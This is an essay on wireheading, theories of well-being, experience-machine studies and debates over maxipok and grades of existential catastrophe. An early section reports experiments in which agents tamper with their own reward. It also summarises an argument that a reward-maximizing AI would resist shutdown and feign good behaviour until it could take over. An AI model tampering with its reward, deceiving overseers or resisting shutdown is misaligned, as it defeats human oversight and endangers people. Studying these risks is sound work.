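### Four kinds of wireheading

The word "wireheading" covers at least four situations:

- Imposed bliss: an AI forces living people into permanent pleasure.
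- Chosen bliss: people enter permanent pleasure willingly, but can't come back.
- Manufactured bliss: an AI turns all the matter it can reach into minds that feel bliss and do nothing else.
- Reward tampering: an AI seizes control of its own reward signal.

We can't infer what happens to people from reward tampering alone. In the experiments of *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), simple software agents had to find a key and open a door. Their reward had an upper limit, much as eating stops being rewarding once we are full. Agents that could tamper with this reward solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents that couldn't. In another task, tampering reduced the successes from 20 out of 20 to none, but the agents harmed nobody in either task.

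A more capable agent might be dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI trying to maximize its reward for all time would have reason to stop people from switching it off, and to behave well until it was strong enough to take over. It might then kill everyone, or keep them somewhere they couldn't interfere. We would have to classify the outcome by what happened to the people and the rest of the future, since the AI's wireheading would only explain how it came about.

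Imposed bliss usually has a different cause from reward tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* separates agents that exploit a badly chosen measure from agents that interfere with the measuring itself. Programmers can replace a bad measure with a better one, but to prevent interference they have to keep the reward out of the agent's control. An AI that floods our brains with pleasure because its goal is pleasure hasn't interfered with the measuring. But if its reward came from a sensor that read our brains for signs of happiness, our brains would be part of the measuring equipment, and flooding them with pleasure would be both imposed bliss and reward tampering.

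### What the schemes say

If we assume for now that each of these futures has lost most of the value it could have had, the schemes classify them as follows.

| Future | Bostrom's 2002 scheme | Bostrom's 2013 scheme | Ord | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed bliss | Crunch, if people never become posthuman; otherwise shriek | Unconsummated realization, if the AI has mature technology; otherwise permanent stagnation | Enforced dystopia at first; desired, if the pleasure makes people want it | Permanent disempowerment |
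| Chosen bliss | Crunch, if it halts development early, as in *Brave New World*; otherwise shriek, or whimper if posthumans drift into it | Permanent stagnation, if it comes before maturity and progress stops; otherwise unconsummated realization | Desired dystopia | Permanent disempowerment, though people gave up their influence willingly |
| Manufactured bliss | Shriek, if the AI or the new minds count as posthuman; otherwise unclear | Unconsummated realization | Extinction, if the humans die and the new minds don't count as humanity; otherwise dystopia | Extinction, if the humans die |

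A future of engineered pleasure most closely matches an example in Bostrom's 2013 paper, a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that lacks some other crucial ingredient. He lists it beside the rich but uninhabited future of unconscious machines, which is almost the opposite because it contains no experience at all.

If people choose a future of engineered pleasure, its category depends heavily on when they choose it. If everyone retired to pleasure machines in the next century and all research stopped, the result would be permanent stagnation, even if pleasure were all that mattered. But if AIs maintained the machines and continued the research, intelligent life from Earth might still reach technological maturity while people remained in the machines. If people made the same choice after technological maturity, it would be a flawed realization only if the result were dismal.

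Engineered pleasure is also a problem for definitions of existential catastrophe based on extinction. The best one Greaves could find was the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Minds that only feel bliss are sentient, but they have no language or science and can't solve problems. The AI that looks after them is intelligent but may feel nothing. A galaxy full of ecstatic minds could therefore contain no being that is both intelligent and sentient, and the definition, read literally, would count this as extinction.

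### Three theories of what is good for us

Whether these futures have lost most of their value depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually distinguish three kinds of theory about this.

Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good for us in itself and only pain is bad. The best life is then the one with the most pleasure after subtracting the pain (Buscicchi 2021, *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*). A hedonist would say that imposed bliss is extremely good for the people who undergo it, even if they fought the AI until the bliss began. Bliss they had chosen would be equally good for them and would avoid the fight.

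A hedonist who is also a total utilitarian wants as much pleasure as possible, so they would consider a future of bliss a catastrophe if it stopped at the Earth, whether the bliss was imposed or chosen. A blissful population of eight billion would have 8 × 10^18 years of pleasure over a billion years, while Bostrom thinks the reachable universe could support 10^54 years of experience.

For a hedonistic total utilitarian, a future of engineered pleasure makes up for the deaths of the people an AI killed to create it, and may be close to the best possible future. Such a utilitarian might regard an ordinary utopia as the flawed realization. If minds designed only for pleasure could get a hundred times as much of it from the same resources, a galaxy of free, creative and fairly happy people would contain only 1% of the pleasure that was possible. A hedonist who cared only about people already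 alive would disagree, because the new minds' happiness does nothing for the people who were killed.

According to desire theories, our lives go well to the extent that we get what we want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) illustrates this with the philosopher Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet for their own sake, without any pleasure. If he gets them, his life seems to go well, and an AI that used electrodes to give him pleasure would ruin it. Most of us want more pleasure than Stoicus does, but many of our desires are about the world outside our heads. As *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* points out, parents want their children to be healthy and to have families of their own, and a machine that simulated this for the parents wouldn't satisfy those desires.

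Desire theories therefore imply that imposed bliss is bad for people as long as they keep the desires they had. This is harder to maintain if the AI changes those desires too, because someone who now wants only the stimulation, and gets it, has no frustrated desires. A desire theorist can reply that the desires that count are the ones people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly, but then has to explain why the old self's informed desires should override the new self's actual ones.

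Bliss is good for people who wanted it and chose it, unless they were confused. Minds manufactured to desire only bliss would have everything they wanted. If manufactured minds instead felt pleasure without wanting anything, they might have no well-being at all.

On an objective-list theory, some things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. A typical list includes pleasure, friendship, knowledge, achievement and freedom. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, which discusses a medical treatment that also puts electrodes in the brain, considers adding authenticity. Being true to yourself doesn't always feel good, so if we value it even when it doesn't, pleasure can't be the only reason. People in imposed or chosen bliss would have pleasure but little else on the list.

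### Could enough pleasure make up for everything else?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values have many parts, that no simple formula such as "maximize happiness" captures them all, and that leaving out even one could ruin the future. An AI that had nearly all our values but lacked our dislike of monotony might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

This argument depends on how the ingredients of a good life combine. If their values are added together, an objective-list theorist could agree with the hedonist about manufactured bliss, because an AI could produce enough pleasure to outweigh all the missing friendship and knowledge. To avoid this, the theorist has to say either that pleasure adds less and less value as we get more of it, or that it is worth little without the other ingredients, just as extra eggs can't make up for missing flour in a recipe.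 Bostrom's phrase "crucial ingredient" suggests something like the second view, although he doesn't say how the ingredients combine.

Hedonists can accept that we value many things. They say friendship and knowledge are good for us because they bring pleasure, and that we came to want them for themselves because they brought it so reliably. Hedonists can also give a practical reason for caring about things other than pleasure. People who aim directly at pleasure may get less of it than people absorbed in work or family, which is known as the paradox of hedonism. Buscicchi treats this as a practical difficulty in pursuing pleasure, not as evidence that something else is good. An AI that controlled the brain directly could avoid this difficulty.

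A hedonist also wouldn't worry about the endlessly repeated experience. Boredom is bad for a hedonist because it is unpleasant, so a mind that never felt it would be missing nothing. Hedonists must decide whether a billion identical replays contain a billion times as much pleasure as one. If not, an AI would have to make its blissful minds differ from one another to increase the total pleasure, which would make the future slightly less monotonous.

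### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his 1989 version, in which you could seem to write a great poem, bring about world peace, or love someone and be loved in return. Nozick asks whether you would enter for the rest of your life, forgetting that you had done so. Everyone else could have a machine too, so you wouldn't have to stay outside to help them.

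If only pleasure is good for us, it seems we should enter the experience machine. Most people reject that conclusion, and for decades philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* shows that in the 2020 survey of philosophers, 13% of 1,642 respondents would enter and 77% would not. PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* suggests that the survey perhaps should have asked what would be rational, since someone might think that life in the machine would be better for them and still refuse, perhaps out of a sense of duty.

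Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested a version of Nozick's 1974 experience machine scenario on 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students. Only 16% chose the machine. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as fear that it would break down.

Another possibility is that people prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In his version, a man tells you that you have spent your whole life in an experience machine by mistake, and offers to disconnect you. People who value reality for its own sake should want to leave.

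De Brigard gave each version of the story to 24 students. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 46% chose to stay in the machine when told nothing about their real lives, 87% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. With only 24 people in a group, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the difference between 46% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The prison version is a poor test of status quo bias, since almost anyone would want to avoid prison. The Monaco version is better evidence, because half the students turned down a life that was real and luxurious.

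They might have had another reason to stay in the machine. As the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out, leaving means losing everyone you know. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) includes a similar story in which you meet your real father and find that he isn't the person you know as Dad. Someone who went back into the machine to be with the father they knew might be acting out of love rather than bias, even if that father was a simulation.

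### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students to choose for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Neither option is the status quo for Boris, and he will forget having made the choice. Of the 77 students who read this version, 55% thought the machine would be best for him.

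That is about 40 percentage points more than chose the machine in Nozick's version. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, used intermediate versions to break down the difference. Removing distracting details added about 16 points, asking people to choose for a stranger added 12, and having the stranger's life already split between the machine and reality added another 12. Status quo bias seems to matter, but even if it caused all of the last two increases, it explains only about 24 of the 40 points.

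Boris's life in the machine is also much more enjoyable than his real one. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could value both reality and pleasure but still choose the machine because it offers so much more pleasure. To separate the two values, Cosker-Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Only eight chose the machine, and seven of them had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

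This seems to show that people think reality matters, but Buscicchi calls choosing reality here a "freebie". If two lives are equally pleasant and you are even slightly unsure that hedonism is true, you may as well take the real one, because you give up no pleasure. People who were 99% sure of hedonism could all have chosen reality. The experiment therefore suggests that few people are completely certain of hedonism, but it doesn't measure how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

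The participants could not answer that the choice made no difference, which is what a convinced hedonist would want to say. Cosker-Rowland checked their written explanations and found only one such person among the 73 who chose reality.

Small changes to the story can greatly change people's answers. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a daily pill that would make nearly all your experiences pleasant without harming your health. They found that 29% of people would choose the machine and 53% would choose the pill. People who take the pill still see the real world and talk to real friends, so it may be a different question altogether. The result suggests that many people object less to artificial happiness than to losing contact with the real world. A future in which everyone took such a pill and carried on with science, art and family life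 needn't be a catastrophe on any of the three theories.

Even the experience machine offers much more than most wireheading scenarios, because its users seem to have friends and adventures. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that this makes the experience machine a poor test of hedonism, and describes a machine that gives a constant high like heroin's, with no virtual world. In this scenario, every sentient being is connected to one. Only 5.3% of participants said this was a good future that we should try to achieve. Of these experiments, this one is closest to a future of permanent bliss. According to the Internet Encyclopedia's article, though, some participants may have imagined the high as boring or disgusting, which it wouldn't be for anyone who felt it.

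### What can these answers tell us?

A majority vote can't show what is valuable. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily mistaken. The best argument from these experiments is that so many people care about reality because it really is good for us, and bias weakens this argument by offering another explanation. Asking experts doesn't help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the machine, and broke the thought experiment's rules about as often.

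Finding a bias in the answers doesn't prove hedonism either. If status quo bias explains why people refuse the experience machine, it may also explain why people already inside want to stay. Weijers concludes that his least biased version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only our experiences matter.

Most of the experiments also concern what would be best for one person. Someone might think that Boris should enter the machine and still be horrified if all of humanity did so forever. A hedonistic utilitarian might want all of humanity to enter but refuse to go in while there were still people outside to help, since persuading two others to enter would create more happiness than entering alone.

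The results are more useful for predicting how people might come to choose engineered pleasure. In the 2018 experiments, 42% of 140 Americans recruited online thought that accepting a place in a machine would be best for them. The figure was 68% in a separate group of 101 who read that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines. If people acted on such judgments, each person who entered a machine would give others a reason to follow.

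But nearly a third still refused. If the same share of the world's population stayed out, about 2.6 billion people would remain, and they could keep having children and developing technology. Letting people choose the machines would lead to an existential catastrophe only if something stopped those who refused from carrying on, or if their descendants kept entering the machines until too few were left to do so. The refusers' children might inherit or learn their parents' reluctance, which would make a complete withdrawal less likely.

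De Brigard's reversed cases suggest that few people would want to leave once inside, even if they had doubts about going in. If nearly everyone in a world of chosen bliss declined an offer to return, we still wouldn't know whether they had made a good choice.

### The reliable genie

Perverse instantiation resembles stories in which a genie twists a wish. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom instead imagines a perfectly reliable genie who will give humanity whatever future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they would still face an existential risk, because the future that looked best when they chose it might turn out to be dismally flawed. An AI that always did exactly what we meant would leave us with the same problem.

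Suppose humanity is deciding whether to wish for manufactured bliss or for a varied utopia of free people, and let the best future be worth 1 and extinction 0. If hedonism is true, bliss is worth 1 and the utopia perhaps 0.01. If hedonism is false, the utopia is worth 1 and bliss perhaps 0.05. For people who give hedonism a 20% chance, the expected values are

bliss: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

utopia: 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.802

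They should wish for the utopia unless they come to think that hedonism is about as likely to be true as false. This assumes that we can measure both theories' values on one scale, which is controversial. Even the better wish leaves a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything, and the loss might go unnoticed. As with the first atomic test, Bostrom would count this as an existential risk even if the choice turned out to be right.

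They could also ask the genie to divide the galaxies equally between the two futures. This would be worth about 0.5 whether or not hedonism is true, so neither side would lose almost everything. But people can only divide the galaxies among theories they have thought of, so if what matters most is something nobody has imagined yet, it would get no galaxies.

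## Does a line between catastrophe and success hide the futures in between?

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, advises anyone acting for the good of humankind as a whole to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If people divided the galaxies equally between two visions of the good, the result might be worth about half as much as the best possible future, but it would still count as a success under maxipok. The rule gives no reason to prefer a future worth 90% as much as the best possible one to a future worth 50% as much, as long as neither counts as a catastrophe.

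In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed with Bostrom that the long-term future matters most, but doubted that we should therefore focus on existential risk. An existential catastrophe is only the most extreme kind of "trajectory change", a lasting shift in how the world develops. Losing a species of dolphin that people loved would be a tiny one. The US Constitution is a larger one, because it has shaped American government ever since and is hard to alter, though its framers could easily have written something different. Extinction is a bigger problem than slightly worse social norms, but we might be able to do much more about the norms.

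Bostrom replied that getting permanently stuck in a very bad state already counts as an existential catastrophe. But he conceded that if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good, the concept of existential risk "will be a less useful tool for thinking about our choices". He gave two reasons to expect a sharper division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many civilizations that are good enough might gradually approach the best path open to them.

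In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the assumption they call "Dichotomy", which holds that, whatever we do, the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value. They conclude that people who care about the long-term future should not work only on existential risk.

### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi compare an action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. They use four quantities:

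- P_x is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe if we take action *x*.
- P_b is the same probability at the baseline.
- K_x is the expected value of the future if we take action *x* and avoid an existential catastrophe.
- K_b is the same expected value at the baseline.

If every existential catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes the expected value of the future by

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

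The term (P_x − P_b)K_b is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The term P_x(K_x − K_b) is its "trajectory impact", which comes from making the successful futures better or worse.

The two can pull in opposite directions. Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance that everyone will die this century. Governments could remove the danger by forming a strong world government, but this would permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and make society more authoritarian, so that all later civilization would be worth 5% less. If the surviving future is otherwise worth 1, the effects of forming the government are

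existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The world government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04. Someone who followed maxipok would form it anyway, because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe at the thresholds Greaves considers. Forming the world government would be the better choice only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

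Suppose instead that the government had a 95% chance of doing no harm and a 5% chance of becoming an inescapable tyranny worth nothing. The expected value would still be 0.95, but the whole loss would now be existential. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 99% to 95%, so someone who followed maxipok would rightly refuse. Maxipok is wrong in the original case because the loss is partial, and if Dichotomy is true, large partial losses hardly ever happen.

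Dichotomy supports putting extinction risk ahead of choices among good futures only if those futures are very close in value. If they ranged in value from 0.95 to 1, a choice among them could still matter more than a one-percentage-point change in the risk of extinction. If they ranged only from 0.999 to 1, that change in risk would matter about ten times as much as the choice between the best and worst of them.

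### Would good civilizations become alike?

Bostrom suggests that good civilizations approach the best path. A civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might almost inevitably go on to achieve 90%, much as a passing object either escapes a planet's gravity or falls towards the planet, rather than hovering halfway.

*Beyond Maxipok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect something like this. To do nearly as well as possible, a civilization has to get many difficult decisions right, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. The excellent futures are therefore ones in which people have some systematic way of making good decisions, and people who have that will probably get nearly everything right.

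MacAskill and Assadi answer with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is good and not care. If learning it would make anyone care, he might avoid the arguments to keep his present desires. He could use half the galaxies for monuments to himself and the other half for flourishing people, which would put the future well between the two clusters.

A more hopeful argument comes from economics. People's selfish desires may be easier to satisfy than their moral ones, so very rich people might spend most of their money on doing good. Suppose someone's satisfaction is

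U = ln(x) + wy

where *x* is what they spend on themselves, *y* is what they spend on doing good, and *w* is the small weight they give to it. They will spend money on themselves until another dollar brings them no more satisfaction than giving it away, which happens when *x* = 1/*w*. If *w* is one in a million, they keep the first million dollars and give away the rest. With a billion dollars, they would give away 99.9%.

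MacAskill and Assadi accept that future people may be rich enough for this to matter, but doubt that the money would go to the right causes. Someone with mistaken ideals might build endless temples to their god. Some selfish desires might also have no limit. A person could want to collect galaxies, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

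Futures could also form two clusters if their value has an upper limit that is easy to get close to. This idea is attractive because hardly anyone would gamble away a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people for a tiny chance of something better. If value levels off just above this utopia, nearly all flourishing futures are worth about the same.

However, the limit has to be in the right place. If it is too high, most good futures will fall far short of it. If it is too low, we may already be close to it, and a long future would add little.

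If the limit on value applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains many alien civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost a straight line over a small enough change, so doubling humanity's contribution would nearly double its value. Someone who believed in the limit would then have to make most decisions as if value had no limit.

A limit on goodness also causes trouble unless badness has a similar limit, and MacAskill and Assadi find a limit on badness very implausible. Imagine that the solar system is about to fill with beings in agony. We could build a machine that might painlessly end civilization first, but if it fails, ten times as many beings will suffer. If that would be ten times as bad, we should use the machine only if it has more than a 90% chance of working. That answer seems reasonable, and it assumes that badness doesn't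 level off as the number of suffering beings grows.

Suppose that one happy solar system is almost as good as any future can be, while each additional star system filled with suffering keeps making a future worse. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach, so a future that filled them all with agony would be roughly 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of such a future would make humanity's survival bad on average. Someone who accepted this might try to hasten extinction, which Bostrom did not intend.

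### Is almost everything worthless compared with the best?

The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be enormously better than nearly any other. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If hedonism is true, valorium might be a computer that produces as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy. On this view, a future without valorium would be worth almost nothing compared with one full of it.

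To establish this, we have to compare valorium with things that people are likely to make. It isn't enough to point out that most ways of arranging matter are worthless, because most ways of arranging matter don't make a car either, and General Motors still makes cars all the time.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But when a light or a sound becomes ten times stronger, it doesn't seem ten times as bright or loud, and pleasure may work similarly.

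Gambles also count against the claim. Suppose you could choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that felt like nothing much. If you would take the guarantee, you probably don't think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better than your own best moments. But we didn't evolve to be happy, so other kinds of mind might have better experiences than we can imagine. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

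### Divided galaxies and divided opinions

Even if valorium exists, different groups might control different parts of space. If a fraction *q* of all resources goes to people who make valorium, the future is worth about *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The distances between stars might make each group's territory so easy to defend that the original division lasts indefinitely.

Suppose these people would control 20% of the resources, so that a future in which we survive is worth 0.2. Raising their share to 21% would add about 0.01 to the expected value of the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add only 0.002, because we would gain one more chance in a hundred of a future worth 0.2. This gain would be even smaller if we expected the future to be worth less.

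This argument might be weaker if there were many independent groups. If 10,000 equal groups each had an independent 20% chance of making valorium, the share that made it would almost always be between 19% and 21%. All the surviving futures would then be worth about the same, and extinction would again be the main risk. But groups that all came from Earth would hardly be independent. A law that gave every star to the richest bidder, or a shared mistake about which minds are conscious, could affect thousands of them at once.

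MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be uncertain whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose someone thinks it is as likely to be true as false, and that if it is false, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The chance that the future is worth between 0.1 and 0.9 is then zero if Dichotomy is true and 80% if it is false, so this person should put the overall chance at 40%.

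A defender of Dichotomy could reply that we should act as if it were true because much more is at stake if it is. But the same reasoning would favor still more extreme theories. Suppose we give a 10% chance to a theory on which valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary goods, 1% to one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, and 0.1% to one on which it is ten billion times better. Multiplying each chance by the size of the benefit gives 100, 1,000 and 10 million. The theory we find least likely would dominate our decisions, and someone could always propose another that outweighed it.

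### Would smaller changes last?

Maxipok might still be good advice if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. Wars, dictatorships and changes in moral opinion have all faded in the past, and perhaps they always will. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, argues that a change counts against this objection only if it could easily not have happened, it lasts for a large part of civilization's remaining history, and we can predict whether it makes the future better or worse.

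MacAskill first argues that human extinction might not leave our part of the universe without a civilization. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilization before the Earth became uninhabitable. Even if that never happened, there is perhaps a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If we put both chances at 50%, our region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing human extinction would then be worth only a quarter as much as it first appears, if the replacements would do as well as we would. To say that they would do better or worse, we would have to predict how good a distant civilization would be, which the sceptics say we can't do.

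The future could become fixed even though the past was changeable, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. MacAskill imagines Stalin escaping death by uploading his mind, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also design children who shared their values, or alter their own brains so that no argument could change their minds. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about the value of the future, measured as variance, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

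These examples show how effects could last, but not always whether they would be good. Immortal rulers, for example, would have more time to repeat their mistakes, but also more time to learn from them. MacAskill's case about dictatorship is stronger, because people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic. But a permanent dictatorship could easily be an existential catastrophe, in which case someone who followed maxipok would already try to prevent it. To show that maxipok misses something important, we need examples of changes that are lasting and predictable but not drastic, and those are harder to find.

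### Grades of success

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, grades the futures that maxipok groups together. The "best feasible" future is one so good that we have about one chance in 10,000 of doing as well or better. A "near-best" future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%. Value doesn't jump at these thresholds, so going from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%.

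The common-sense utopia might not even be mostly great. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to size, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The common-sense utopia is much smaller than that society, so it would achieve even less.

Its citizens might also be making a terrible mistake without noticing. They might own conscious computer programs and delete them once the programs had finished their work. If they gave the programs the vote instead, the programs might soon outnumber them and take control of society, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. The citizens might also ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

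Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger by treating the value of the future as several numbers multiplied together. Suppose there are five, for things like freedom, happiness and diversity, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.05 on the other has an average score of 0.81, but its value is only

1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05

The expected value of the future in this model is about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible future, about 1.5% of futures are mostly great. Most futures are clustered near zero, and the better ones form a long, thin tail rather than a second cluster.

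Success can still be hard to achieve on a moral view that gives size little importance. Suppose the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things each approach a separate limit as their amounts grow, and one solar system is enough to get at least halfway to either limit. A civilization could then fill every reachable star system with happiness and still fail to be mostly great if it used one star's worth of resources to cause suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill call views like this "fussy" and think most plausible moral views are fussy in some way.

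Some AI safety researchers have used a longer scale, which relies mainly on concrete comparisons:

| Grade | How good the future is |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | It achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak utopia | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilizations |
| Pretty good | It is worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
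| Conscious "meh" | It is worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious "meh" | It is in the same range, but contains little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows |

Moorhouse and MacAskill's grades distinguish only between successes, while this scale also separates an empty future from a terrible one. But anyone who values a future by adding up the lives in it would rate the common-sense utopia as only a conscious "meh", because the higher benchmarks are futures that fill the whole reachable universe. The label is misleading, since the people in that utopia would be far better off than we are.

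### What should replace maxipok?

Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it makes no sense to call it false. Any such rule sometimes gives the wrong answer, so we should ask how often it gives good ones compared with other rules that people might actually use. If someone followed maxipok in ten decisions, gained 0.01 in each of nine and lost 0.04 on a world government in the tenth, they would still gain 0.05 overall.

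Cotton-Barratt also thinks that MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger form of Dichotomy than maxipok needs. He suggests that most lasting changes that are predictably harmful would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been. If so, these changes are themselves existential catastrophes, which people who follow maxipok will already be trying to prevent. Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can allow for exceptions such as a universe divided between good and bad civilizations.

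MacAskill and Assadi want us to work on "grand challenges", events whose surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. For example, countries could write treaties on digital minds that expire unless renewed, or temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space. They could also prevent any single country or company from gaining control of advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt replies that these are suggestions, and that MacAskill and Assadi haven't shown that pursuing them would do more good than following maxipok.

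But small lasting effects are hard to estimate. If the world government made the future 0.5% worse instead of 5% worse, forming it would be the right choice, and probably nobody could tell the two cases apart in advance. Beckstead notes that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. He therefore leans towards broad improvements, such as better education, science and political systems, over trying to cause particular changes in the distant future.

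Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Rival governments can promise not to do anything that might kill everyone, even if they disagree completely about what a good future would be. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever.

*Beyond Maxipok* proposes that, besides avoiding catastrophe, we should try to make it more likely that the future belongs to people with a good way of reflecting on their decisions and correcting their mistakes. Like Bostrom's argument for keeping options open, this proposal doesn't depend on knowing what the best future is. But we don't yet know everything that good reflection needs, and if we committed to a version with something missing, we might never be able to add it. The post therefore recommends encouraging honesty, cooperation and the search for truth now, and leaving the design of any permanent system until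 later.

### Below zero

Moorhouse and MacAskill's multiplication model leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't multiply to a negative number. In the model, making a civilization larger can only improve it. But a civilization that made animals suffer on every planet would do more harm the further it spread. Just allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so a civilization that was cruel to both animals and digital minds would count as good.

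The formula for existential and trajectory impact has a similar gap if we give every existential catastrophe a value of 0. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a successful future worth 1, a 9% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 1% chance of a terrible future that is really worth −1. A precaution that turned the terrible future into extinction would have no existential or trajectory impact, because the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe would still be 90% and the successful futures would be no better. Yet it would raise the expected value of the future by 0.01, as much as the world government would gain by ending the risk of extinction.
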